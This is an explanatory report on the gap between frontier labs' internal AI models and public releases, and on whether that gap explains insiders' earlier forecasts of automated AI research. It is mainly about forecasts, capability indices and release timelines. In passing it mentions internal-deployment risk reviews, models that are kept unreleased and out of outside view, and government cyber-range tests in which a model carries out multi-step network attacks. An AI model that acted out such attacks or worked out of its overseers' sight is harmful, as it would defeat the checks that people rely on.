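# How far AI labs' internal models run ahead of public releases, and whether that explains insiders' earlier forecasts of automated AI research

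## The forecast gap and the argument about a head start

Frontier labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their staff use new models for real work before the public can, and leading figures at OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI systems to take over much or all of AI research before the end of the 2020s. Surveys of academics and other experts have produced dates a decade or two later. The forecasts differ by years, but an unreleased model usually reaches the public within months. The gap is therefore hard to account for with one natural explanation, that people inside the labs have already worked with the next model.

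An insider here is someone who works at a frontier lab and can use its unreleased models or hear about them from colleagues. An outsider relies on what is public. Most professors and professional forecasters are outsiders, as are the many people in the AI industry whose employers build products on other companies' models.

AI research automation means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers and engineers, but usage of the term varies widely. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies it to any use of AI that speeds up AI research and development (R&D), which would include an ordinary coding assistant. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, means a system that could build its own successor with no human involved. Forecasters therefore need to state which threshold they mean when they give a date for automation.

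### The dates

OpenAI has given the most specific targets. In an October 2025 livestream, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. On 6 September 2026, the company announced that it had reached the intern goal by its own measurements. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

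This is well short of automating the job. People at the company still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue. Over the preceding six months, agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes the system planned for 2028 as one that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input.

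Anthropic has given an earlier date, predicting artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches capable people across most intellectual work, by early 2027. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argues that this prediction implies, at a minimum, AI systems that can fully or almost fully automate AI R&D. Clark's own estimate is a little later. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) puts the chance of AI R&D with no human involved at 60% or more by the end of 2028. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* adds a 30% chance by 2027, which puts Clark's even-odds date in 2028.

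The largest survey of the wider field is now three years old. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, questioned 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Anyone with a recent paper at one of six leading AI venues could be invited, wherever they worked, so the sample was not purely academic. Of the 39 tasks in the survey, the closest to AI research was researching and writing a high-quality machine-learning paper. Respondents gave even odds that AI could do this within 19 years, or by about 2042, and that it could replicate such a paper within 12 years.

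The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly panel of AI scientists, economists, industry figures and policy researchers, and also polls superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. One round, in November and December 2025, dealt with AI R&D directly, but the highlights in the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cover a coding benchmark, hiring, company valuations and data centres, and give no date for automating research. The closest question was about AGI, in a round from April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert thought an AGI milestone 80% likely before 2100. If it came, the median expert expected it in 2050 and superforecasters expected it in 2047.

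| Who gave the date | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, as Redwood Research reads it | AI systems can do all or virtually all AI R&D | Early 2027 |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher works under human supervision | Target of March 2028 |
| Clark | A system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved | 60% or more by end of 2028 |
| Grace and colleagues | AI can research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper | Even odds by about 2042 |
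| Grace and colleagues | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Even odds by 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Most panellists agree that a commercial system outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | Median of 2050 |

### How much of the gap is wording

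The closest match in the table is between OpenAI's automated researcher in 2028 and the machine-learning paper in 2042, a difference of about 14 years. The difference between Clark's date and the panel's AGI median is about 22 years. Both figures are only rough measures of the forecast gap.

Some of the gap exists because the milestones for 2047 and 2050 are broader. They require machines to surpass people at every task, or in every desk job, and AI research is one job among hundreds. The panel's definition also requires the system to be commercially available, so a lab that automated its own research with a system it kept in-house would meet Clark's definition but not the panel's.

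Breadth matters less to anyone who thinks automated research would quickly speed up everything else, since the other jobs would soon follow. Outsiders tend to doubt this. METR (2025), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a small pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute. It asked eight experts and ten superforecasters for the chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress before 2029. The median was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. When both groups were told to suppose that AI systems had outdone human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, the medians rose only to 20.5% and 18%. A forecaster with those views could accept an early date for automated research and still put AGI decades away.

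The figures also reflect different degrees of confidence. Altman used the word "plausible", and March 2028 is a company goal, whereas the survey dates are those by which respondents thought an event was as likely as not to have happened. Treating a goal as a median may make the gap look wider than it is.

Survey answers also depend on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would surpass people at every task and others when every occupation would be fully automatable. These are nearly the same event, yet the answers were 2047 and 2116. For the "every task" milestone, the median was 34 years away among people who were given years and asked for probabilities, but 17 years away among those who were given probabilities and asked for years. That difference is larger than the 14-year gap at issue here. The "every task" date also came forward by 13 years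 in the year since the previous survey, though dates for specific tasks moved by only one year on average. A new survey might well bring the 2042 figure closer.

The two sides are close on narrower technical questions. The institute's panel also estimated when a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. Experts said 2030 and superforecasters said 2028. Much of the disagreement seems to be about whether systems that can do long coding tasks will go on to do research, and how soon.

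It is also unclear how closely ordinary lab employees' forecasts match their leaders'. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 27 AI industry professionals, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents divided their probability among slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and autonomous researchers compress years of work into months or days. Economists gave this scenario an average probability of 14.0%, and superforecasters gave it 12.6%. The industry and policy respondents, whom the study mostly treats as one group, also rated it the least likely of the three.

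Across the survey, differences between groups were much smaller than differences within them. In the pooled AI group, the middle half of the answers for slow progress ranged from 16.5% to 60%. This spread is a reason not to speak of "the insider view", but it does not refute the gap. The rapid scenario requires capable robots as well as automated research, and the 27 industry respondents came from both well-funded startups and companies with frontier models.

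### Interviews on both sides

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) put the same questions to insiders and academics. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven were research scientists at frontier labs (in this study, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic). Four had left such companies. Nine were academics: three professors, a postdoctoral fellow and five PhD students. The other five worked at large technology companies, a startup and nonprofits.

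One question was whether a fairly clear, continuous path already leads to AI systems that can "meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models", or whether large obstacles remain. Most of the current lab researchers saw a clear path through incremental improvement. The academics' views varied, and several thought that progress would need conceptual breakthroughs. Former lab researchers had mixed views.

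Researchers' views did not always follow their affiliation. One professor described automated research as an enormous search over design choices and saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. A PhD student argued that current language models would not produce ideas that shift a paradigm, partly because nobody can tell in advance which ideas will do so. Fifteen of the 25 separated having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. The two camps may disagree about automation because they disagree about whether good judgement about ideas will come with scale or needs something new.

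Seventeen participants also expected a similar sequence, in which AI gets very good at programming before it can do research. By contrast, when respondents to the 2023 survey named an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated, the most common category was "Computer and Mathematical".

The interviews are better evidence that a split exists than of its size. The non-random sample drew seven participants from literature searches on terms such as "intelligence explosion" and ten from personal networks and recommendations, which favours people who already had opinions on the subject. Field alone developed the coding scheme, and Anthropic's model Claude sorted the transcripts into the categories behind the charts. With only seven current lab researchers and nine academics, different answers from two or three people would change the overall pattern. The study also doesn't give dates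 by group, so readers cannot tell how many years separate their forecasts.

The four former lab researchers may have mixed views because they lost access to unreleased models. If that access made the path to automated AI research look clear, people might become less sure without it. But doubters may also be more likely to leave, and four people are too few to tell which explanation is right.

### The argument in four steps

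The case against explaining the gap by early access runs as follows.

1. Insiders' main private evidence about the future of AI is early sight of models.
2. That sight comes months before the public's.
3. Months of early sight can justify only a small shift in a forecast.
4. So a gap of years needs another explanation.

Premise 1 rules out other kinds of private knowledge. If insiders also know about unpublished research results, failed experiments or plans for the next training run, a short lead in models is weak evidence of how much they know overall. "What insiders know besides the newest model" tests this premise, and "What staff on different teams can see" covers how much of that knowledge any one employee has.

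Clark's forecast also complicates the premise, because he says he reached it by looking at "all the publicly available information". If so, an early date doesn't require private evidence. A co-founder's private experience could still influence how he reads public benchmarks, because someone who has watched internal models follow a trend has more reason to trust it. Early dates have also come from outside the labs. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, which Field and colleagues discussed with their participants, has AI automating its own development during 2027, although co-author Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI.

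Premise 2 is about measurement. An internal model's lead in ability can be larger or smaller than its lead in months suggests. "What it means for an internal model to be ahead" separates the two, and "How long the lead has been, from GPT-4 to late 2026" gives the dates. Many of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected the lead to grow, and "Why labs release quickly or hold models back" discusses whether it could.

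Premise 3 rests on the intuition that an outsider who waits a few months will see the same model. If the model alone justified moving a forecast by ten years, outsiders should move theirs by about as much once it came out. The premise could fail if a model were far better than the public trend had led people to expect. "How far an early look can move a forecast" works out how much better it would have to be.

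The conclusion in step 4 follows only if the gap is more than a matter of wording. The main alternatives to early access as an explanation are selection (people who expect fast progress are more likely to join a lab), culture (labs encourage talk of automated research, while universities reward scepticism), incentives (labs answer to investors), and different ways of extrapolating from the same public trends. Insiders' forecasts could turn out right under any of these explanations, so finding the cause of the gap would not settle whose dates are more accurate. The section "What the forecasting record shows" compares both groups' earlier predictions with what happened.

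## What it means for an internal model to be ahead

When someone says that a lab is six months ahead of the public, they could mean the time between any of several pairs of dates. They could also mean that outsiders will need six months of progress to get a model as good as the lab's best. For the same model, one of these measures can be several times as long as another.

### From training run to general release

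A large language model first learns to predict text in pretraining, which is long and expensive. By the end, staff close to the run know how good its predictions are, which gives them a rough idea of how capable the finished model will be. Post-training then turns the raw model into an assistant that follows instructions and works through long tasks. Developers save snapshots along the way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos 5.1 describes tests on several of them, including an earlier "helpful-only" version without safeguards. A lab therefore has several versions of a model before release, and staff may try some of them while training continues.

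First internal use comes next, and Anthropic now holds a review before it starts. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's August 2026 risk report, describes this review as brief and based mostly or entirely on evidence from older snapshots. Anthropic at first allowed only limited use of an internal model known as Model 2, in places with better controls. Wide internal use follows. Anthropic's researchers and engineers used Mythos 5.1 extensively in their daily work before its release, and the company treats that experience as its main evidence that the model cannot replace them.

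Outside testers may also get access before the public does. METR could use Mythos 5.1 for ten business days and read its reasoning. METR also received scores on 212 benchmarks and interviewed an Anthropic employee. For a short time, its testers knew much of what insiders knew about the model.

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic published its results and released the model in two forms. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone, with safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has the same weights (the numbers set during training) but looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly.

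These last stages can also come months apart or out of order. In March, Fortune (2026) reported on a leaked draft announcement of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic planned to offer first to organisations that could use it to strengthen their own code. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that testers at the UK AI Security Institute found a newer snapshot outperformed the earlier ones a month after launch. So a date applies to a particular snapshot, even when the model's name stays the same.

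### The dates that matter to a forecaster

Suppose a lab finishes pretraining a model on 1 January and its staff start using it on 1 March. The lab publishes test results on 15 April and releases the model to the public on 1 July. Counting from the end of pretraining, the lab is six months ahead. The calendar lead, which runs from first internal use to public release, is four months. But outsiders who read the test results learn roughly what the model can do just six weeks after staff start using it.

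Those six weeks matter most for a forecast. Someone estimating when AI will automate research needs to know how good the best model is, and can learn much of that without using it. The schedule for Mythos Preview was similar. Anthropic began using an early version internally on 24 February 2026, according to the summary page *Claude Mythos Preview*, and published detailed results six weeks later without making the model generally available.

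Insiders keep some of their advantage even after a company publishes results, because the company chooses which ones to publish. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic redacted many of its internal measures of how much AI speeds up its research. People who work with a model every day also notice strengths and weaknesses that benchmarks miss.

Even after a model's general release, outsiders may not be able to tell how capable it is. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* argues that Anthropic's safeguards made it impossible to measure directly what Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, could do. Testing without the safeguards would produce a score for a model the public cannot use, and a score with them could change whenever Anthropic adjusted them. Anthropic also lists "frontier LLM development safeguards" for Fable 5. Outsiders who try the public version may therefore underestimate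 what the same weights can do for AI research inside the company.

### What counts as internal deployment

Researchers disagree about how to define internal deployment, and therefore about when it starts and ends. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define it as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization". They worry about powerful systems that nobody outside the company can examine, and expect companies to keep some of their most advanced systems in-house, possibly for as long as those systems are in use.

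*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) instead defines internal deployment by the work a model does. A model counts as internally deployed if it performs "privileged tasks", which shape the developer's own research, development or infrastructure. These include AI R&D, generating training data and evaluating other models. A model can meet this definition even if customers can also use it.

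Charnock and colleagues chose this definition because the exclusive one leaves out models that do sensitive work inside a lab while also being available elsewhere. For example, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes heavy use of Mythos Preview within the company while some customers also had access. Under the exclusive definition, the model's internal deployment ended when the first customer got access, even though Anthropic's engineers were still using it as before.

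The exclusive definition is closer to the question of what outsiders cannot yet see, while the privileged-task definition is more useful for asking how much AI helps build its successors, which it can do even when a lab has no head start. Internal deployment here means any use of a model for real work inside the company that built it, even if the public can use it too. A lab whose engineers work all day with its own public model therefore has extensive internal deployment but no calendar lead.

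A lab could still be ahead on the day it releases a model if its staff can use more computing power to run it than paying customers can. Charnock and colleagues point out that extra computing power while a model works can greatly raise its effective ability.

### Models with no release date

Before September, Mythos 5.1 was awaiting release, so its calendar lead was going to end on its release date. Other models are never released. Anthropic told the news site Axios that it trains and evaluates "many different exploratory versions of models that we don't intend to release", and that Model 2 is one of them. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* adds that staff use Model 2 heavily for coding, agentic work, and generating data.

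A model like this has no calendar lead because it never gets a public release date. A more useful measure is when the public gets a model at least as good, which may already have happened, since an unreleased model isn't necessarily better than a public one. The same August report also mentions a Model 1, which thezvi describes as broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. Counting a lab's unreleased models would therefore be a poor way to measure how far ahead it is.

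### Converting ability into months

Measuring a capability lead requires a common scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model. It uses item response theory, a statistical method that exam boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers. The method estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, choosing the values that best fit the scores:

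expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. When C equals D, the model's expected score on the benchmark is 50%. A model can get an index score without being run on every benchmark, as long as its benchmarks overlap with those used for other models.

Only the difference between C and D matters, so adding ten points to every C and D would leave the predictions unchanged. Doubling every C and D while halving every a would also leave them unchanged. The scale therefore has to be set by convention. Anthropic calculates its own version, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), from results on its internal benchmarks, and sets Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from June 2024, at 130.

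The conversion to time is a division:

capability lead in months = index gap ÷ index points gained per month

The result depends heavily on the pace used as the denominator. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a post about Mythos Preview, gives Anthropic's own estimates of the pace on the AECI. If the trend changed with Claude Opus 4.5, the pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. If it changed one model later, with Opus 4.6, the pace rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year. The table applies these rates to Model 2's reported lead of 1.5 points and to the gap of about 8 points between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, a figure taken in the post from a graph.

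| Assumed pace, AECI points per year | Points per month | A 1.5-point lead | An 8-point lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 months | 6.2 months |
| 28.8 | 2.4 | 0.6 months | 3.3 months |
| 67.4 | 5.6 | 0.3 months | 1.4 months |

A given capability gap equals fewer months when the field is moving faster. The lowest rate of progress now looks like the best one for converting the gap into months. In September, after comparing several newer models, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had been a one-time jump that raised the whole trend line, and that progress since then fits the earlier pace. The 67.4 figure comes mostly from that jump.

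### How far ahead was Model 2?

The August risk report called Model 2 "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", according to thezvi, who gives two figures that seem to conflict. Model 2 led by only 1.5 points on the AECI, apparently over Mythos 5, and thezvi reads that lead as about a month of progress. The first row of the table shows nearly the same lead. But on a test meant to measure how close a model is to substituting for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview.

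That test, CoBench, gives a model Anthropic's codebase, logs, internal messages and documents as they stood at a past moment. The model has to find the root cause of a problem that the company's engineers later solved, and another AI model grades its answer against the cause they found. Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff entirely would score at least 85%. Model 2 closed a little over a third of the gap between Mythos 5's score and 85%. But 85% is a minimum, and CoBench doesn't test other parts of a researcher's job, such as choosing a good research question.

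The formula cannot turn the CoBench gap into months. It works only if scores improve at a steady rate, and Mythos 5 scored lower than the earlier Mythos Preview.

thezvi also suggests that Model 2 was several releases ahead for internal purposes, because the risk report compared it with the very large jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. This is weak evidence. Anthropic made the comparison in order to say that Model 2 was *not* a jump of that size, which leaves room for anything smaller. The CoBench scores are a better reason to think that Model 2 was further ahead at AI research than in general.

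A lead of this kind is plausible because a general index covers many subjects. If a model improves a great deal on a tenth of the benchmarks and not at all on the rest, its overall score will barely change. thezvi guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and did not give it a full range of general skills. Training on the company's own tools and code could also raise a CoBench score without making the model a better researcher elsewhere.

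METR found a similarly uneven pattern when it tested Mythos 5.1. The model did markedly better than Fable 5 and Opus 5 at a version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, though METR thought Anthropic might have trained it on similar tasks. On two tests that required more judgement, one in open-ended research and one in conceptual argument, the model fell short of experts. AI R&D involves both kinds of work, so even "ahead at AI research" may be too broad.

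There are also reasons to be careful with the CoBench result. According to thezvi, Anthropic left out problems that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably, which puts that model, and perhaps others with similar strengths, at a disadvantage. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5, yet Anthropic's staff found it somewhat more useful for this sort of work. The company suggests that Mythos 5.1 may have cut its investigations short. A gap of 12.5 percentage points is harder to dismiss, but it comes from a single test that Anthropic designed and ran.

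The one-month figure is no more certain. In September, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 an AECI score of 159.46, with a 95% interval from 156.30 to 165.46. That interval is about nine points wide, or seven months of progress at the older pace. The gap between two models is probably more certain than either score, because errors partly cancel when both are tested on the same benchmarks. But a gap of 1.5 points is still consistent with no general lead, or with a lead of a few months.

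Whatever its size, the general lead did not last long. In the September results, Mythos 5 trailed Opus 5 by 1.3 points and Mythos 5.1 by 2.5 points. Fable 5.1, which the public could use, has the same weights as Mythos 5.1. By this measure, outsiders had a model about as good as Model 2 within seven weeks of 15 July, the last day the August report covers. The AECI cannot show whether they had also caught up at AI research.

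### Why Anthropic's scores do not fit Epoch's scale

An AECI score of 162 doesn't correspond to 162 on Epoch's public leaderboard. The two indices use different benchmark results, so the same model can score differently on each, and a point may represent a different amount of progress. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic originally gave its index a name that readers could confuse with Epoch's, then changed it a day after publication. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* also raises the possibility that Anthropic optimises its models more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate their scores relative to Epoch's independent tests.

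Scores from different editions of the AECI don't match exactly either, because Anthropic recalculates every score when it adds models and benchmarks. Mythos Preview scored about 161 on the April graph. Mythos 5, which Anthropic introduced as the most capable model it had ever trained, scored 159.46 in September. Comparing the two scores would suggest that Mythos 5 was the weaker model. Anthropic says that these shifts are well within its error bars, but they are large enough to obscure a difference of 1.5 points, so a gap is usable only if both scores come from the same edition.

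The AECI therefore shows roughly how far Model 2 was ahead of Anthropic's own released models. A full measure of the capability lead would compare the best internal model with the best public model from any company. If OpenAI or Google has already released a model better than Anthropic's internal one, an Anthropic employee using that internal model hasn't seen more advanced capabilities than the public has, even if the model is a month ahead of Mythos 5.

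## How long the lead has been, from GPT-4 to late 2026

Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for fifteen weeks before the public could use an Anthropic model of similar ability. Few other cases can be dated as reliably. Estimates for some older cases reach ten months, but those estimates count from the end of a training run or the first news of a research project, when most staff had no model to use yet.

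| Model | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining, about August 2022 | Public release, 14 March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o1 | News of the Q* project, November 2023 | Release of the first o1 models, 12 September 2024 | About 10 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first version | Training, between late January and late April 2024 | Public release, June 2024 | 2 to 5 months |
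| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, second version | The same training dates | Public release, October 2024 | 6 to 9 months |
| o3 | Results published, 20 December 2024 | Public release, 16 April 2025 | Nearly 4 months |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | Gold-medal result announced, July 2025 | Release of an open model with a gold-medal score, November 2025 | About 4 months |
| Mythos Preview | First internal use, 24 February 2026 | Results published, 7 April 2026 | 6 weeks |
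| Mythos Preview | First internal use, 24 February 2026 | General release of Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | 15 weeks |
| OpenAI's model behind 722 maths manuscripts | Manuscripts published, 6 October 2026 | Still unreleased on 26 November 2026 | At least 7 weeks |

Only the Mythos Preview rows start at first internal use, as the calendar lead does, so the last column doesn't show a trend. Anthropic presumably finished pretraining Mythos Preview before 24 February, so its wait would be longer than fifteen weeks if the table counted from the end of pretraining, as it does for GPT-4.

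### From GPT-4 to the 2025 olympiad

In *How useful is the information you get*, a post on Redwood Research's blog, Buck and Anders list GPT-4 among a few big cases where insiders knew about a model's abilities well before outsiders. They would have liked to learn sooner that it was "qualitatively more intelligent than one might have expected". But staff did not have a useful assistant for the full seven months between GPT-4's training and its release, because post-training took up part of that time.

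The ten months for o1 are a different measure, because they run from an early research result to a product. o1 was OpenAI's first reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem in writing before it answers. News outlets reported in November 2023 that OpenAI had an internal project called Q*, which Buck and Anders treat as the origin of o1. Some staff probably had good evidence in 2023 that the method worked, but a model as capable as o1 may not have existed until well into 2024.

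That evidence was still very valuable, because reasoning models sped up progress. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its capabilities index (the ECI) has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. o1-mini, one of the two models released that September, scored 136.6, while the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main conventional model, scored 129.4. That gap of about seven points is more than a year of progress at the slower pace and about six months at the faster one. Anyone who knew in late 2023 that the method would work had reason to expect a steeper trend, which is more useful to a forecaster than knowing how good the next model is.

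The only clue for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an essay from late January 2025, in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "Sonnet's training was conducted 9-12 months ago", which means between late January and late April 2024. But Anthropic released two versions under that name, in June and October 2024, and Amodei did not say which he meant, so the wait before release could have been anywhere from two to nine months. It is also unclear whether "training" included post-training. If both versions came from one pretraining run, as the shared name suggests, the longer figures include four months when the public was already using the first version.

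Outsiders knew about o3, the successor to o1, months before they could use it. Epoch AI's model list dates its publication to 20 December 2024 and its release to 16 April 2025. In between, anyone could read the scores that OpenAI had chosen to publish, but only staff and testers could try the model on their own problems. Forecasters were barely behind if they trusted the scores, but almost four months behind if they wanted to see the model fail at a familiar task.

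The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, shows how hard it can be to decide when public models have caught up. In July, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. In late November, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, which anyone could download, and reported a gold-medal score on the same problems. That is a lag of four months, but the true lag may be longer, because by November the problems and their solutions had been online since the summer.

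It may also be far too long. Within days of OpenAI's announcement, the researchers Yichen Huang and Lin Yang got solutions to five of the six problems from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that was already public, by having it repeatedly check and revise its own proofs. So the public was either months behind or hardly behind, depending on whether a model's ability includes what a skilled user can get out of it with extra effort.

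### Mythos Preview in spring 2026

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, after spending 24 hours reviewing whether the model might damage internal systems. It arranged the review because signs during training had pointed to very strong general abilities, so people close to the training run knew something about these abilities before the review began.

Six weeks later, on 7 April, selected organisations that maintain important software got access, for cybersecurity work only. This was the first time Anthropic had published a system card without a general release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, describes weeks or months of internal use before a possible release as normal practice at frontier labs, so six weeks is towards the short end.

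The public got a comparable Anthropic model on 9 June, nine weeks after the 7 April announcement, when the company released Fable 5 (Nolan 2026, in Fortune). Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which the selected organisations received as an upgrade. Anthropic told them to expect Mythos 5 to be comparable to Mythos Preview, or somewhat stronger, in most cases.

In some fields, the public was still waiting after 9 June. When Fable 5's safeguards detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic estimated that this would happen in fewer than 5% of sessions, but those sessions include the work that had led it to restrict Mythos Preview. The company also temporarily suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the launch. Meanwhile, Anthropic's staff had Mythos 5 before 9 June, and by the summer they were using the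 unreleased Model 2.

Fifteen weeks is too long in other respects, because it counts only Anthropic's own releases. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, just over eight weeks after Anthropic's staff started using Mythos Preview. A week later, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos at finding security vulnerabilities, and that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos, was generally available. By that comparison, the public could use a model similar to Mythos Preview in one of its strongest areas 16 days after learning that Mythos Preview existed.

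However, GPT-5.5 may have matched only an early version of Mythos Preview. AISI later tested a newer snapshot, which was the first model to complete both of the institute's cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model has to carry out a multi-step attack. The institute's finding also covers only one field.

Epoch AI's list of general ability scores shows how quickly competing releases can overtake an internal model. The best public score was 155.9 on 5 February 2026, for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, and 159.4 by 23 April, for GPT-5.5 Pro, after releases from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Each score has a wide error margin, but if the scores are about right, public models gained 3.5 points in eleven weeks. Staff at any lab whose internal model was less than 3.5 points above the public best in early February would have lost their lead by late April, even if their own employer had released nothing.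 The list has no score for Mythos Preview, so it is unclear how far ahead of the other models it was.

### METR's access to four companies' internal models

Mythos Preview was an unusual model from one company. A broader check would compare several labs' best internal models with the best public ones at a single moment, and METR was in a position to do this in early 2026. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes an exercise, run from February to March, in which METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. METR published its findings on 19 May.

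METR reportedly found none of these models significantly more capable than the best ones that companies had publicly documented by 19 May. The *Progress Report* does not include that comparison, so the finding deserves less weight than the release dates. If the finding is right, outsiders could read within two or three months about models roughly as good as those the four companies had in February and March.

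That limit is loose. The word "documented" covers Mythos Preview, which the public could read about from April but could not use. An internal model as strong as Mythos Preview would therefore have passed the comparison, even though the public could not use such a model from Anthropic until June. "Significantly" allows for a small lead, and some of the models may have been in use for weeks before METR saw them. The companies could also have built better ones between March and May. The comparison is therefore evidence against a secret model in early 2026 that was a year ahead of everything published, but not against an ordinary lead of a few months.

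METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise that METR carried out between August and October 2026. The same comparison for those months would be a stronger test, because people inside the labs began to describe a much wider gap that autumn.

### Unreleased models in autumn 2026

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November 2026, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. It drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the companies. They said that recent advances in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research had shocked researchers, and that many employees no longer believed the models could be released safely. Some people at the companies were asking whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Mills added that the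 internal models had not yet reached the point of surpassing human intellect in virtually every field.

Some of the evidence is public. *AI“奥本海默”时刻* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reports two examples. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts produced with a GPT model that it had never released. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. He had used an unreleased version of Claude. The team behind Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, verified the proof.

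Anyone can examine these results, so they are much better evidence than an anonymous description. They show that models inside both companies could contribute to mathematics at a level nobody had publicly demonstrated with a released model. It is harder to tell whether staff had a longer lead than in the spring, or whether the public was seeing the best work of models that were otherwise only a little ahead.

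Published proofs are peaks by their nature. A lab publishes the problems that its model solved and has no need to list those on which it failed. It can also put far more computing power and mathematical expertise into each problem than most customers can, so its results may look out of reach even to customers with the same model. Suppose that a model has one chance in a thousand of proving a certain theorem each time it tries, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one proof in N attempts is:

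chance of success = 1 − (1 − 0.001)^N

In an invented example where each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of producing a proof, ten attempts give a 1% chance of at least one proof, and a thousand give 63%. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that misses an idea once is likely to miss it again, and some theorems may be beyond a weaker model however often it tries. Still, a single spectacular proof is weak evidence of how the same model would do on an ordinary problem at an ordinary price.

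The 722 manuscripts are harder to explain by luck, because a model that produces hundreds of results is doing more than occasionally getting one right. They make a real capability lead in mathematics likely. But a lead in one field may not extend to others, as Anthropic's Model 2 had already suggested in the summer. Mathematics suits current training methods especially well, because a computer can check many of the answers. Choosing a good research direction matters more for automating AI research, but a computer can't check that choice in the same way.

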